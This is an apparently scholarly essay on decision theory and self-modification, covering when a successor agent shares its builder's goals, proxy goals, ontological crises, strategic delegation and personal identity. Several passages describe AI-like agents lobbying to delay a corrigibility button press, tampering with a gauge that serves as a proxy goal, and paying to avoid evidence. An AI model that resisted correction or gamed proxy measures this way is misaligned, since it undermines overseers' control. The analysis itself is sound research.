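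Suppose two agents approach a narrow bridge. If both give way, they get 2 each. If only one insists on crossing first, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they collide and lose 10 each. An agent whose prior makes it 95 per cent sure that the other will give way expects 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35 from insisting and 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 from giving way. If both have that prior and commit to insisting, they collide. Either could have avoided this with a policy of giving way to anyone who is sure to insist, but agents that knew about that policy could exploit it.

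Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents don't refuse to learn and needn't fear information. They respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Demski and colleagues give an example that supports him, in which a UDT agent uses evidence exactly as much as the predictor it faces does. The predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses of a biased coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand. It then tosses the coin again, asking for $10 on heads and offering $100 on tails. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the chance of another head is 11/12. If the predictor rewards the agent for what it would have done after seeing those same tosses, paying is worth 100/12 − 110/12, a loss of about $0.83, so the agent refuses. If the predictor instead considers what the agent would have done after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses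 it saw.

Soto accepts that an updateless agent can learn, but argues that it must still choose which lessons to act on, and that agents with different priors may make incompatible choices. Yudkowsky's description doesn't remove that problem, since an agent's past self may have wanted it to react badly. An agent that always builds copies of itself might keep reproducing the same mistake.

One compromise is to have a small, slow-learning part of the agent choose policies that the rest follows for a long time. The slow part can eventually revise those policies, so an early mistake needn't be permanent. But this gives up some of UDT's stability. If the slow part currently favours paying in counterfactual mugging and expects that it may later favour refusing, it has reason to build a successor that will always pay.

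### Classifying the successor

If all four premises hold, the replacement test gives a tie. An exact copy is among the best successors a UDT agent could build, and building one isn't self-modification. If another program would follow the same policy using fewer resources, the agent might build that instead, but the resources saved would be its only advantage over a copy.

When a premise fails, a UDT agent prefers a successor that differs from itself. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects the two buttons would rather have a UDT 1.1 agent face them, or even a machine that can only press green. The builder with fuel would rather have a successor that is bound to send the fuel. Building any of these successors counts as self-modification under the test, just as it does when a CDT agent builds a one-boxer.

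Two UDT agents can have different priors, so comparing decision theories isn't enough. Suppose the coin has landed heads and a UDT agent is choosing between two successors that both run UDT. The first has the builder's original prior and treats the toss as an observation, so it pays. The second takes the builder's current beliefs as its prior, so it is certain of heads and refuses. Under the builder's original prior, the first is worth $4,950 and the second is worth nothing. An updating agent with the same knowledge would prefer the second by $100.

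## What counts as a change of utility function?

Two agents can share a decision theory and a prior but have different goals. The original classification of successors had no category for such a pair, and to add one we have to say when two utility functions count as different. Comparing code isn't enough, because two programs can contain different numbers and still make the same choice in every case. Two exact copies can also contain the line "get reward for me" and have different goals, since "me" refers to a different agent in each.

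### The same preferences in other numbers

The agent in America valued a fully competent successor at 9, a cruder one at 7.8 and building nothing at 7.6. If it multiplied every utility by 10 and subtracted 50, these options would be worth 40, 28 and 26, and it would still build the competent successor. The same goes for any positive multiplier k and any constant c. If U′ = kU + c, then for every option

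E[U′] = k × E[U] + c

so the option with the highest expected U also has the highest expected U′. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat such rescaling as unproblematic, because it leaves the order of preference as it was. A successor that uses U′ wants what its builder wants.

Other changes to the utilities matter, even some that keep the outcomes in the same order. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain outcome with utility 6 and an even chance of outcomes with utility 10 or 0. It chooses the certain outcome, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 5. If it builds a successor that squares every utility, the successor values the certain outcome at 36 and the gamble at 50. The successor still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but it takes a gamble that its builder would refuse.

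The constant also has to be added to the value of the whole outcome. Suppose one job takes two days and is worth 5 a day, while another takes four days and is worth 2 a day. The totals are 10 and 8. If the builder adds 3 to the value of each day, the totals become 16 and 20, and the successor takes the slower job.

Even multiplying a utility function by a positive number can matter once an agent shares a decision with others. In a forum comment about bargaining, Treutlein points out that adding up several utility functions is underspecified until someone chooses a scale for each. Suppose one plan gives the successor 10 and its partner 0, while another gives them 4 and 8. The second plan has the higher total, 12 against 10. If the builder had doubled the successor's numbers, the first plan would win by 20 to 16. The doubled function describes the same preferences but has more weight in the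 sum, so a builder that expected utilities to be added would have reason to inflate the successor's numbers.

Learning a fact doesn't change an agent's utility function either, though it can change everything the agent does. The agent in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* runs a car factory and can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car is worth 2 before a button press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The agent therefore builds petrol cars until people press the button and electric cars from then on. Its utility function stays the same throughout, because the function takes the state of the button into account, though someone watching the factory might think the agent's goal had changed.

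The fixed function also determines which successors the agent would build. Before the press, it wouldn't want to build a successor that would ignore the button and keep making petrol cars, because each step after the press would then be worth −20 instead of 10. An agent that valued petrol cars at 2 regardless of the button would want that successor. Even with a fixed goal, the agent still cares about when the press happens. In the paper's simulations, it gives up some production to lobby for a later press whenever it has any power to do so. The lobbying stops if electric cars are worth 2 after the press, and if they are worth more, the agent lobbies for an earlier press.

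### An estimate or a replacement

People disagree about whether the successor in China must have a new utility function. One side argues that the builder's function, U, might depend on information available only in America. The successor would then have to optimise the best estimate of U it could make in China, which isn't U itself, so building the successor is clearly self-modification. The other side replies that an ideal agent only needs to predict the results of its acts, not see them. The successor may learn things its builder didn't know and revise its probabilities, but its utility function stays the same.

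The answer depends on how the successor uses the estimate. Let θ be the fact in America that matters, and let o be what the successor has observed in China. Its estimate for an act a is

E[U(a, θ) | o]

which is the expected value of U if it does a, given o. An agent that picks the act with the highest estimate is simply maximising expected utility, and the function whose expectation it maximises is U. When new evidence e about θ arrives, the same rule tells it to use E[U(a, θ) | o, e] instead.

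But the builder could also calculate the estimate once and install the result as the successor's utility function, V(a) = E[U(a, θ) | o]. Because θ doesn't appear in V, no evidence about θ can change which act maximises V.

Suppose a flood is coming and the successor can protect only one of two valleys. The builder wants to save the harvest, but only the records in America show which valley it is in. Given what anyone in China knows, the harvest is 70 per cent likely to be in the northern valley.

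| | Harvest in the north | Harvest in the south | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the north | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Protect the south | 2 | 8 | 3.8 |

At first, an agent with U and an agent with the frozen function V both protect the north. Then a clerk in America, who is right 90 per cent of the time, reports that the harvest is in the south. This raises the probability that it is there from 30 per cent to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 per cent. The agent with U now values protecting the north at about 2.1 and protecting the south at about 6.8, so it switches to the south. The agent with V still values them at 7 and 3.8, so it continues to protect the north.

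The frozen agent can believe the clerk and correctly predict that the flood will destroy the harvest. It still doesn't care, because V assigns value to protecting a valley and none to saving a harvest. So the two agents differ in what they want, even if they agree about all the facts.

The two agents also differ in how much they value the clerk's report. The agent with U expects 7 units without the report and 8.6 with it, because it will protect the south whenever the clerk tells it to and will usually be right. It would therefore give up as much as 1.6 units to get the report, while the agent with V would give up nothing.

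A successor shares its builder's utility function if it revises its estimate of U when evidence arrives, and has a new one if the estimate is frozen. The accuracy of the estimate doesn't matter in either case. Each side of the dispute is therefore right about one of these designs, and the story of the agent in China doesn't specify which one the builder uses.

The builder may have little reason to care about the difference. If no news from America will ever arrive, both successors will protect the north. If the report will arrive but an agent that can use it costs 2 units more to build, the frozen agent is the better choice. Those who see self-modification here add that the builder may have to use whatever materials are available, and the resulting successor may reason perfectly but have a utility function only roughly like the builder's. Like the crude agent, it may still be worth building,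 so an agent can have reason to create a successor with different goals even when nobody is predicting or rewarding its choices.

A successor with a frozen utility function can still respond to local events. Suppose high water usually means lost crops, so the builder gives its successor the goal of keeping the reading on a river gauge low. The successor will react to every change in the reading, but it will never check whether a low reading still means the crops are safe. If moving the gauge would lower the reading, its goal gives it a reason to do so.

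Changing the utility function is the wrong way to keep an estimate up to date. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent, which judges the future by its current utility function, will want to become an agent that doesn't learn if learning changes that function. In the flood example, suppose the successor starts with V as its utility function, and its program replaces V with a new estimate whenever the clerk reports. After any report, this agent protects the same valley as the agent with U, but before the report it judges everything by V. It thinks there is a 34 per cent chance that the clerk will send it south, where its act would be worth 3.8 instead of 7. It therefore expects to lose 0.34 × 3.2 ≈ 1.1 units by reading the report, and would give up as much as that to avoid reading it.

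So one agent would pay to open the clerk's letter and the other to leave it sealed, although both would act the same way after reading it. To pass on U, the builder has to leave θ inside the utility function and make the successor uncertain about θ.

### When the model of the world changes

An agent can revise its estimate of U only while its model of the world contains the things that U refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes what happens when the model no longer contains them. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent can no longer use its utility function to evaluate states of the world, so it can't plan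 until it finds a way to translate the function into the new model.

An agent could avoid this problem by caring only about its own perceptions, since every model it adopts has to account for those. AIXI does so by maximising the reward it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

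De Blanc instead proposes building a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state s at U(φ(s)), the utility of the old state it corresponds to. The map can be probabilistic, so a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

The agent chooses this map together with a second one that goes from the old model to the new. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. It chooses the maps so that the result is as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The agent does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations that the two models predict. It matches states only by how they behave and ignores their names.

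De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places. A computer search matched the new corridor's ends with the old ends, its second place with the old second and its fourth with the old third. The search split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third. The agent's utility is then 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

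Other goals are harder to carry over. Suppose the four old places had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the agent preferred to be further right. De Blanc's map gives the utilities in the top row of this table. In the bottom row, the utilities rise in even steps from one end to the other, which is an equally natural choice.

| | Left end | Second | Middle | Fourth | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
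| Using de Blanc's map | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| In even steps | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

Suppose the agent must choose between staying in the fourth place and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the right end and a 30 per cent chance of the left end. The gamble is worth 2.1 in either row. An agent that used the map would take it, and an agent that used even steps would stay. The old function doesn't determine which choice is right, because it gave utilities to only four places.

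De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. The search got stuck at several solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. So two exact copies that each ran the search once from different random starting points might adopt different utility functions after learning the same fact.

If the new model only renames the states of the old one, the translation is exact and the utility function hasn't changed in any way that matters. In other cases, it seems best to compare the successor with what its builder would have become. The agent in America would also have to translate its utility function if it learned that the corridor had five places. If the successor uses the builder's method and gets the same result, its new function reflects what it has learned. If the builder gave it a different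 method, then the builder changed the goal in advance, even though the two agents agreed about every state in the old model.

De Blanc also suggests doing the translation before the agent is switched on. A programmer would write a utility function for one model that people understand, and an automatic procedure would extend it to every other model the agent might adopt. The agent would then have a single utility function covering all of those models, so finding out which one was correct would be ordinary learning.

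### What behaviour can't show

Each agent's utility function is stipulated in these examples. Someone who could only watch a successor act would find it much harder to tell whether its builder had changed its goal or its decision theory.

Everitt and colleagues show that any policy is optimal for some utility function. Given a policy π, they define a utility function that is 1 whenever the agent's latest action is the one π prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility function maximises its expected utility by following π, even if π tells it to burn a banknote every Tuesday.

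In a related result, Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. They suppose that an observer knows an agent's complete policy and wants to recover the pair that produced it. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This holds because one planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. They also give these pairs, which fit any policy π.

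| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following π, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following π, 0 otherwise |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations favours these far-fetched pairs over sensible ones. Each far-fetched pair takes hardly more description than the policy itself, whereas a pair that fits our ordinary judgement of a person has to describe both what the person wants and the many ways they fall short of it. We can also reverse any sensible pair by supposing that the person wants the exact opposite and systematically does the reverse of what would achieve it. The reversed pair is about as simple and fits the behaviour just as well.

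Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, so their result assumes a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable. That is a gap in the result, but it doesn't help the observer much. More observation doesn't help either, since the observer already knows everything the agent would do. They conclude that the observer has to add normative assumptions about the agent's goals or its reasoning, which no behaviour could establish.

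A CDT agent stranded in the desert, caring only about survival and money, could build a successor that pays its rescuer. It could give the successor the same utility function but switch it to TDT, or keep CDT and add a new goal, so that the successor values keeping a promise as much as $1,500. In town, a successor with the new goal would give up $1,000 to keep its promise. The driver would rescue either successor, since both would pay.

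These two agents act differently in other cases. If the driver asks for $2,000, the promise-keeper, which values keeping its promise at $1,500, won't pay, while the TDT agent would pay almost anything less than the $1,000,000 at which it values its life. If the driver asks for a promise of $1,000 but would have rescued anyone, the promise-keeper still pays, while the TDT agent keeps its money once it knows that the rescue didn't depend on payment. In Newcomb's problem, the promise-keeper takes both boxes because nobody has promised anything, while the TDT agent takes one.

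But these tests rule out only one CDT agent. Another could pass every test if its utility function rewarded it for doing whatever a TDT agent with the builder's goals would do. This seems like a cheat, because it hides a decision theory inside a goal. We can exclude it by requiring that utility depend only on money and survival, as decision theorists in effect do when they fill a table with dollar amounts. The requirement is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, and we couldn't have inferred it from the agent's behavior.

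The builder has the successor's program, so it can experiment on it as well as observe its behaviour. A planner gives a policy for every reward function, so two planner-reward pairs that behave the same now may behave differently once the builder changes the rewards. If the builder sets the value of keeping promises to zero, the CDT agent stops paying the driver, while the TDT agent still pays. If it sets the value of survival to zero instead, the TDT agent no longer has any reason to pay. A successor that follows a list of instructions would pay in both cases.

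This works only if some part of the program stores the utilities separately. A machine with one arm, or a long table of responses, may have no such part to adjust. Whether the builder of such a machine changed its goal or its decision theory may then depend only on which description is convenient.

The builder doesn't need that answer to choose between the designs. The promise-keeper would lose money to every careless driver, so the TDT agent is the better successor if such drivers are common, unless it costs more to build.

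### Hiring a manager with a different goal

The promise-keeper has a goal that its builder doesn't share, and the builder gave it that goal because of how someone else would respond. Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers wrote about it in 1985. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses how competing firms pay their managers, and shows that owners who care only about profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it, as long as each manager knows the other's incentives.

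As a numerical example of their model, suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. The firms choose their outputs at the same time. If both maximise profit, each makes 20 units and the price is 60, so each earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

One owner now hires a manager and pays according to a mixture of profit and sales revenue:

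O = α × profit + (1 − α) × sales

Costs affect O only through profit, so the manager acts as if each unit cost α × 40, which is 25 if α is 0.625. Fershtman and Judd point out that a risk-neutral manager behaves the same if the owner adds a fixed salary or multiplies O by any positive number.

If the rival makes q units, the owner would want to make (60 − q) / 2, but the manager makes (75 − q) / 2. The rival knows this and cuts its own output to avoid driving the price down further. The manager ends up making 30 units and the rival 15. The price is then 55, which leaves a profit of 15 per unit, so the owner earns 15 × 30 = 450 and the rival earns 15 × 15 = 225.

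The plan works only if the rival knows about the contract. If the rival didn't know and went on making 20 units, the manager would make 27.5, the price would fall to 52.5 and the owner would earn about 344, less than without a manager. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, reasoning that contracts usually last long enough for competitors to learn their terms.

The contract also has to bind the owner. If the rival makes only 15 units, the owner would earn the most, about 506, by making 22.5. So the owner has a reason to overrule the manager at the last moment, just as the hitchhiker has a reason not to pay once he is safe. A rival that expected the owner to overrule the manager wouldn't cut its output so far.

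The rival's owner can hire a manager too. If one manager acts as if each unit costs k, the other owner does best with a manager who acts as if it costs 35 − k/4. Each owner's choice is the best response to the other's only when both managers act as if the cost is 28.

| | Unit cost each firm acts on | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner delegates | 40 and 40 | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
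| One owner delegates | 25 and 40 | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both owners delegate | 28 and 28 | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |

Both owners are worse off than if neither had delegated, though their customers pay less. But neither has reason to stop delegating, because an owner who stopped while the rival kept its manager would earn only 256.

The best goal for a manager depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd find that if the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, each owner wants a manager who keeps sales low, because a high price at one firm encourages the other to charge more. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so it doesn't have this reason to give its manager a goal other than profit.

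Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017) find that the standard results may fail if the owner has to negotiate the manager's pay, since the bonus then no longer depends only on what is best for the owner. A builder that writes its successor's utility function is less likely to have this problem, because the successor can't bargain before it exists. In Brady's *Sales or Profits* (2025), managers choose for themselves whether to maximise profit or sales before they choose their outputs, which is closer to an agent that edits its own goal. In the example above, the owner gains from a change of goal only if the right mixture of profit and sales is available. A manager who maximised sales alone, ignoring costs, would make about 47 units against a profit-maximising rival and earn the firm only about 311.

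The owner's utility function doesn't change in any of these cases. The owner wanted profit before hiring the manager, hired the manager to get more of it, and still prefers a profit of 450 to one of 400 afterwards. By this standard, hiring is an ordinary choice that results in an agent with a different goal.

The manager may not even have a different goal. A manager who wanted only profit, but mistakenly believed that units cost 25, would also make 30 of them. If an invoice showed the true cost of 40, the mistaken manager would correct its belief and want to make fewer, while the one with the sales contract would carry on, much as the frozen agent did after hearing from the clerk.

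Suppose the owner is a program and, instead of hiring anyone, rewrites itself to maximise O. Its later choices follow a new utility function, but it adopted that function because the result ranks higher under the old one. Wanting profit is therefore not reflectively stable here, unlike wanting paperclips in the ordinary case. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody responds to the agent's choice of policy.

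The new program may also change its goal. It treats a unit as costing 25, so it values the outcome with outputs of 30 and 15 at (55 − 25) × 30 = 900. If it can visibly delegate too, its best successor acts as if a unit cost only 2.5. That successor would make 45 units and the rival 7.5, at a price of 47.5, which the program values at 22.5 × 45 = 1,012.5. The original owner's profit would be 7.5 × 45 = 337.5, less than the 400 it earned before any changes. To prevent this, the owner could forbid further changes or give its successor the fixed goal of making 30 units. But as Fershtman and Judd point out, owners who are unsure about demand or costs don't want fixed instructions, because they want their managers to respond to actual conditions.

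## What would make a successor the same agent?

An owner that rewrites itself to pursue a mixture of profit and sales can keep rewriting itself, and after enough changes we might ask whether the same agent still runs the firm. "The same agent" can mean an agent of the same sort or the very same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that someone who loses much of her memory and changes her character may no longer be the same sort of person, but saying so presupposes that she still exists. Whether she still exists depends on whether the earlier person and the later one are one thing or two. Exact copies of an agent in America and China are two agents of the same sort.

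A builder could care about either kind of sameness, and there are at least six ways to define what it might be looking for.

### Six criteria

On the physical criterion, a later agent is the same as an earlier one if it runs on the same hardware, allowing for gradual repairs. People ordinarily keep track of machines this way, and it rarely leaves two candidates for being the original, because one computer seldom becomes two. But if someone wipes the computer and installs a program whose goal is to make staples, the hardware is the same and nothing is left of the agent whose goal was to make paperclips. The case of a person is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone replaces Charlie's memories with those of Guy Fawkes. Philosophers who think people are organisms say he is still Charlie.

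Another criterion is that the two agents have the same code. This is appealing because a program responds to a given input in the same way on every machine that runs it correctly. But if an agent replaces a slow sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same result, its code changes, and few people would say that a new agent had taken over.

We could instead require the same policy, so that both agents would respond identically to every possible history. An agent affects the world only through what it does, so the people it affects have little reason to care about anything else. This criterion also allows for learning, because a complete policy already specifies how the agent responds to whatever it learns. But it is too strict about mistakes. Suppose an agent that controls a river's sluices finds that it misplaces a decimal point whenever the gauge reads exactly 9.99 metres.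 Correcting the error changes its policy, so it would count as a different agent even if the river never reaches that height.

Both of these repairs would pass a test that required only the same decision theory and utility function and let beliefs differ. That test seems reasonable, since beliefs ought to change with the evidence, while an agent's goal and way of choosing explain what it does with the evidence. But unrelated agents could pass it too. Two teams that have never met could each build a CDT agent that wants as many people as possible to have enough food. The two agents might disagree about most facts, and one could carry on after the other was destroyed. It is a stretch to call them one agent, even though they would be allies.

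Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of TDT, suggests that two agents are the same if they are instances of the same decision algorithm. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent and her psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. An agent who overlooks that she and her twin are computing the same thing will defect and get $999,000 less than if both had cooperated, so it is useful to know when two agents meet this criterion.

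But the criterion is easily met, because a decision algorithm is only a small part of the person who runs it. Two strangers playing a simple game may do the same calculation and make the same move, but they would draw different pictures if asked for one that would make a child laugh. Likewise, a Predictor can be sure that a man will take one box without knowing what he would draw. Under this criterion, the Predictor's records may even count as an instance of the man, since Yudkowsky and Soares allow the Predictor to represent an agent with notes on scratch paper.

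Under the last criterion, approval, a successor is the same agent if its predecessor would approve of building it, however much of the hardware or code has changed. This criterion bears most directly on the decision to build. By approval alone, though, an agent that approves of building a toaster is the same agent as the toaster. Arbital's reflective stability is narrower, because it also requires the successor to think like its builder in some respect.

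Approval also isn't transitive, as being the same agent must be. If A is the same agent as B, and B is the same agent as C, then A is the same agent as C. The firm's owner approved of a successor that would raise profits. That successor would approve of another that would bring profits below their original level, but the owner would not. People can also become someone they wouldn't have approved of. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden, 2012) discusses a young leftist who knows that he will want to make a different donation when he is 60. Each self prefers to make its own donation whatever the other does, though both would rather make neither donation than both. The young man may disapprove of his older self, even though they are the same person.

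### Five successors

The table shows how the criteria apply to four successors, each on a new computer, and to an ordinary agent that has kept running for a day.

| Later agent | Same hardware | Same code | Same policy | Same theory and goal | Same algorithm | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the goal is indexical | Yes | If worth the cost |
| Crude agent | No | No | No | No | No, except on easy problems | If worth the cost |
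| CDT agent's LDT successor | No | No | No | No, new theory | No | If the prediction is still to come |
| Agent with a frozen proxy goal | No | No | No | No, new goal | In part | If later news won't matter much |
| Ordinary agent a day later | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new inputs | Usually |

An exact copy differs from the original only in its hardware, unless its goal refers to the agent that has it. For example, two robots programmed to get the battery for "me" have the same code and policy but different goals, because each is trying to get the battery for itself. An agent that requires proof before approving a successor may also be unable to approve an exact copy of itself.

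The crude agent has almost nothing in common with its builder, but the builder approves of it because it needs few resources. On an easy problem it may do the same calculation as its builder, so under the algorithm criterion the two can count as one agent for some decisions and as separate agents for others.

The LDT successor keeps its builder's utility function but chooses differently, which is what its builder wants if the Predictor hasn't yet made its forecast. If the builder overwrote itself instead, the entry under hardware would change to "yes", but the Predictor would respond to the new program in the same way on either computer.

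The agent with a frozen goal is the hardest to classify. It keeps trying to protect the northern valley even after the clerk reports that the harvest is in the south. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as a collection of rules that takes beliefs and goals and selects an action. If goals are inputs, this agent computes its builder's function on a different input, and the two make the same choice only until the report arrives. If the goal is part of the function, they compute different functions from the start. So anyone applying this criterion first has to decide whether goals are part of the algorithm or inputs to it.

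An ordinary agent should qualify as the same agent a day later under every criterion, but it may fail two of them. An agent that stores what it learns by altering its own program will have slightly different code every day. And an updating agent that hears about counterfactual mugging before the coin toss will not approve of its later self, which will refuse to pay after learning that the coin landed heads, even though learning this is the only change.

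The column for theory and goal comes closest to ordinary judgement, except in the case of the two strangers. We could exclude that case by requiring the later agent to have inherited its memories, goal and way of choosing from the earlier one. This requirement resembles the psychological-continuity view of personal identity, some version of which most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have endorsed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But two agents can both meet the requirement by inheriting everything from the same predecessor.

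### One agent becomes two

Parfit gave the best-known treatment of this problem. His *Personal Identity* (1971) takes a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. There appear to be three possible outcomes.

1. The man doesn't survive. But people have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one half reached a new body. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?"
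2. He survives as one of the two people. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one of them and not the other.
3. He survives as both. But they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so it is hard to deny that they are two people, and one man can't be identical with two.

Parfit answers by separating survival from identity. In his view, the man's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and the only unusual thing is that there are two of them. Regarding the division as death would be like thinking that a drug that doubled your remaining years would kill you, except that after a division the extra years run at the same time.

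Identity is one-to-one and all or nothing, but what matters in survival needn't be limited to one successor, and Parfit thinks most of it comes in degrees. The argument doesn't depend on a psychological view of survival. Parfit (1993) points out that even someone who thinks that only the continued existence of enough of the brain matters could accept the argument, because each resulting person has enough of it. David Lewis had claimed that identity and mental continuity can each be what matters, but in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* Parfit denies that both can be.

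An agent that wants a river managed can easily accept Parfit's conclusion. Suppose it copies itself onto two computers and deletes the original. The number of floods the copies prevent doesn't depend on which of them, if either, is the original agent. Parfit remarks that nobody thinks the question "Is it the same machine?" must always have an answer, and this agent has no reason to look for one.

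Whether a successor is the same agent matters more to an agent with a selfish goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which surgeons are about to put one person's brain into another's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of the two pays a large sum beforehand. If both are entirely selfish, Parfit's argument suggests that the one whose memories and character will continue has a reason to pay, whether or not that continuation counts as identity. This is plausible for people, but a program's selfishness could take other forms. Its designer might define "me" as whoever inherits the program's memories, or as whatever runs on computer A. No discovery about identity could show that the designer had chosen the wrong definition, though one might serve the designer's purpose better.

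Robert Nozick tried to save identity with his closest-continuer view (1981), which holds that a later person is the same as an earlier one only if they continue the earlier person closely enough and more closely than any rival. If two candidates tie, as in Wiggins's case, neither is the earlier person. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) notes that this may make "person" look like a merely practical notion, but defends the view as an externalist theory of what personal identity is. It is externalist because whether someone is the earlier person can depend on facts outside them.

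This can lead to odd choices. Suppose an agent cares only about the reward its closest continuer gets, and someone is about to replace it with two equally good copies, each of which will get 10. Because the copies tie, neither will be the agent, so it expects 0. If it has one copy destroyed, the other becomes its closest continuer and it expects 10. It would give up almost all of that 10 to destroy a copy that has everything it hopes to pass on. An agent that cared about both copies would expect 20 and would give up some reward to protect them.

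Nozick's view could still be a correct account of how people use the word "same". It also lets a person's own priorities help determine which kinds of continuity count most. If an agent leaves one successor on its old computer that gives the most weight to hardware, and another elsewhere that gives the most weight to memories, each may be the closest continuer by its own measure. Both could be right to consider themselves the same agent, and the original would still have to decide which to support.

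### Tomorrow's self as another agent

If identity isn't what matters, an agent's later self may have no special place in its reasoning. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a version of this idea in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He claims that the attitudes someone ought to have now don't directly depend on the attitudes they have at other times, and that their beliefs about what they think at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about what other people think.

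Hedden supports this with a case like Parfit's. A teletransporter in New York vaporises Pre and creates two perfect duplicates of her, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Lefty then learns something new. To work out what Lefty should believe, we need to know what evidence she has, but not whether she is Pre. The standard rule for updating beliefs requires someone's new beliefs to fit their own old ones, so it applies to Lefty only if she is Pre. Hedden thinks a rule of rationality shouldn't depend on such an obscure fact.

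Hedden's thesis gives the practical side of the view, which is that a person's options are only the decisions they can make now. A hiker at a swollen creek can decide to wade across, but crossing isn't one of his options if he doubts he can do it. Similarly, nobody can choose tomorrow's act today. They can only make a decision now and predict what their later self will do about it.

On this view, as on Demski and Garrabrant's, persisting and building a successor have the same status. An agent can still care about its later self. Hedden allows that people may have reason to care about their future, but he thinks their present preferences should reflect that concern.

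The usual objection is that agents who reason this way can lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and, if it rains, a 75 per cent chance of a flood. By the time it sees the rain, it will have forgotten one weather report and will put the chance of a flood at 65 per cent. A bookmaker pays it a cent to take two bets today and, if it rains, will pay it another cent to take a third. The amounts below are Hedden's.

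| | Rain and a flood | Rain, no flood | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's two bets together | +$30 | −$70 | −$5 |
| Tomorrow's bet | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair when the bookmaker offers it, so the extra cent is enough to make the agent accept, and the agent loses about $5 whatever happens. Hedden replies, much as Schwarz does in defending CDT, that the agent's two selves resemble the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can do badly together without either being irrational.

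The agent does have a reason to build something, though. It now expects tomorrow's bet to lose an average of $10 if it rains, so it would pay nearly $5 today for a successor certain to refuse the bet. It would pay the same for a way to bind its later self to refuse.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, uses Hedden's view to criticise updateless decision theory. Suppose both of the Predictor's boxes are transparent, and an agent can see that they are full. Its earlier self had good reason to want it to take only one. If the earlier self could have bound the later self to do so, it should have, and justifying that doesn't require an updateless theory. But an intention isn't binding, and if the later self is free to choose, DiGiovanni thinks it should take both boxes, because it already knows that the million is there.

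The same reasoning applies to Parfit's hitchhiker once he reaches town. To explain why he doesn't simply pay, DiGiovanni imagines that the hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets him and the driver in town, and the driver demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, since the driver is harmless and her son is already safe. On the time-slice view, the hitchhiker's later self is in the same position. Defenders of UDT would object that this assumes the later self should decide by what it knows now, which is the point in dispute. DiGiovanni's distinction between intending and binding is useful either way, because a builder can write the payment into its successor's program, while a man in the desert may only be able to intend to pay.

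### Plans that carry over

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) thinks Hedden makes the mistake behind Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At any single instant an arrow occupies one place and isn't moving, but that doesn't mean it never moves. Similarly, even if someone's evidence at each moment settles what they should believe at that moment, there may be rules about how their beliefs change. A policeman's order not to move is a rule of this kind, since nobody can break it at a single instant.

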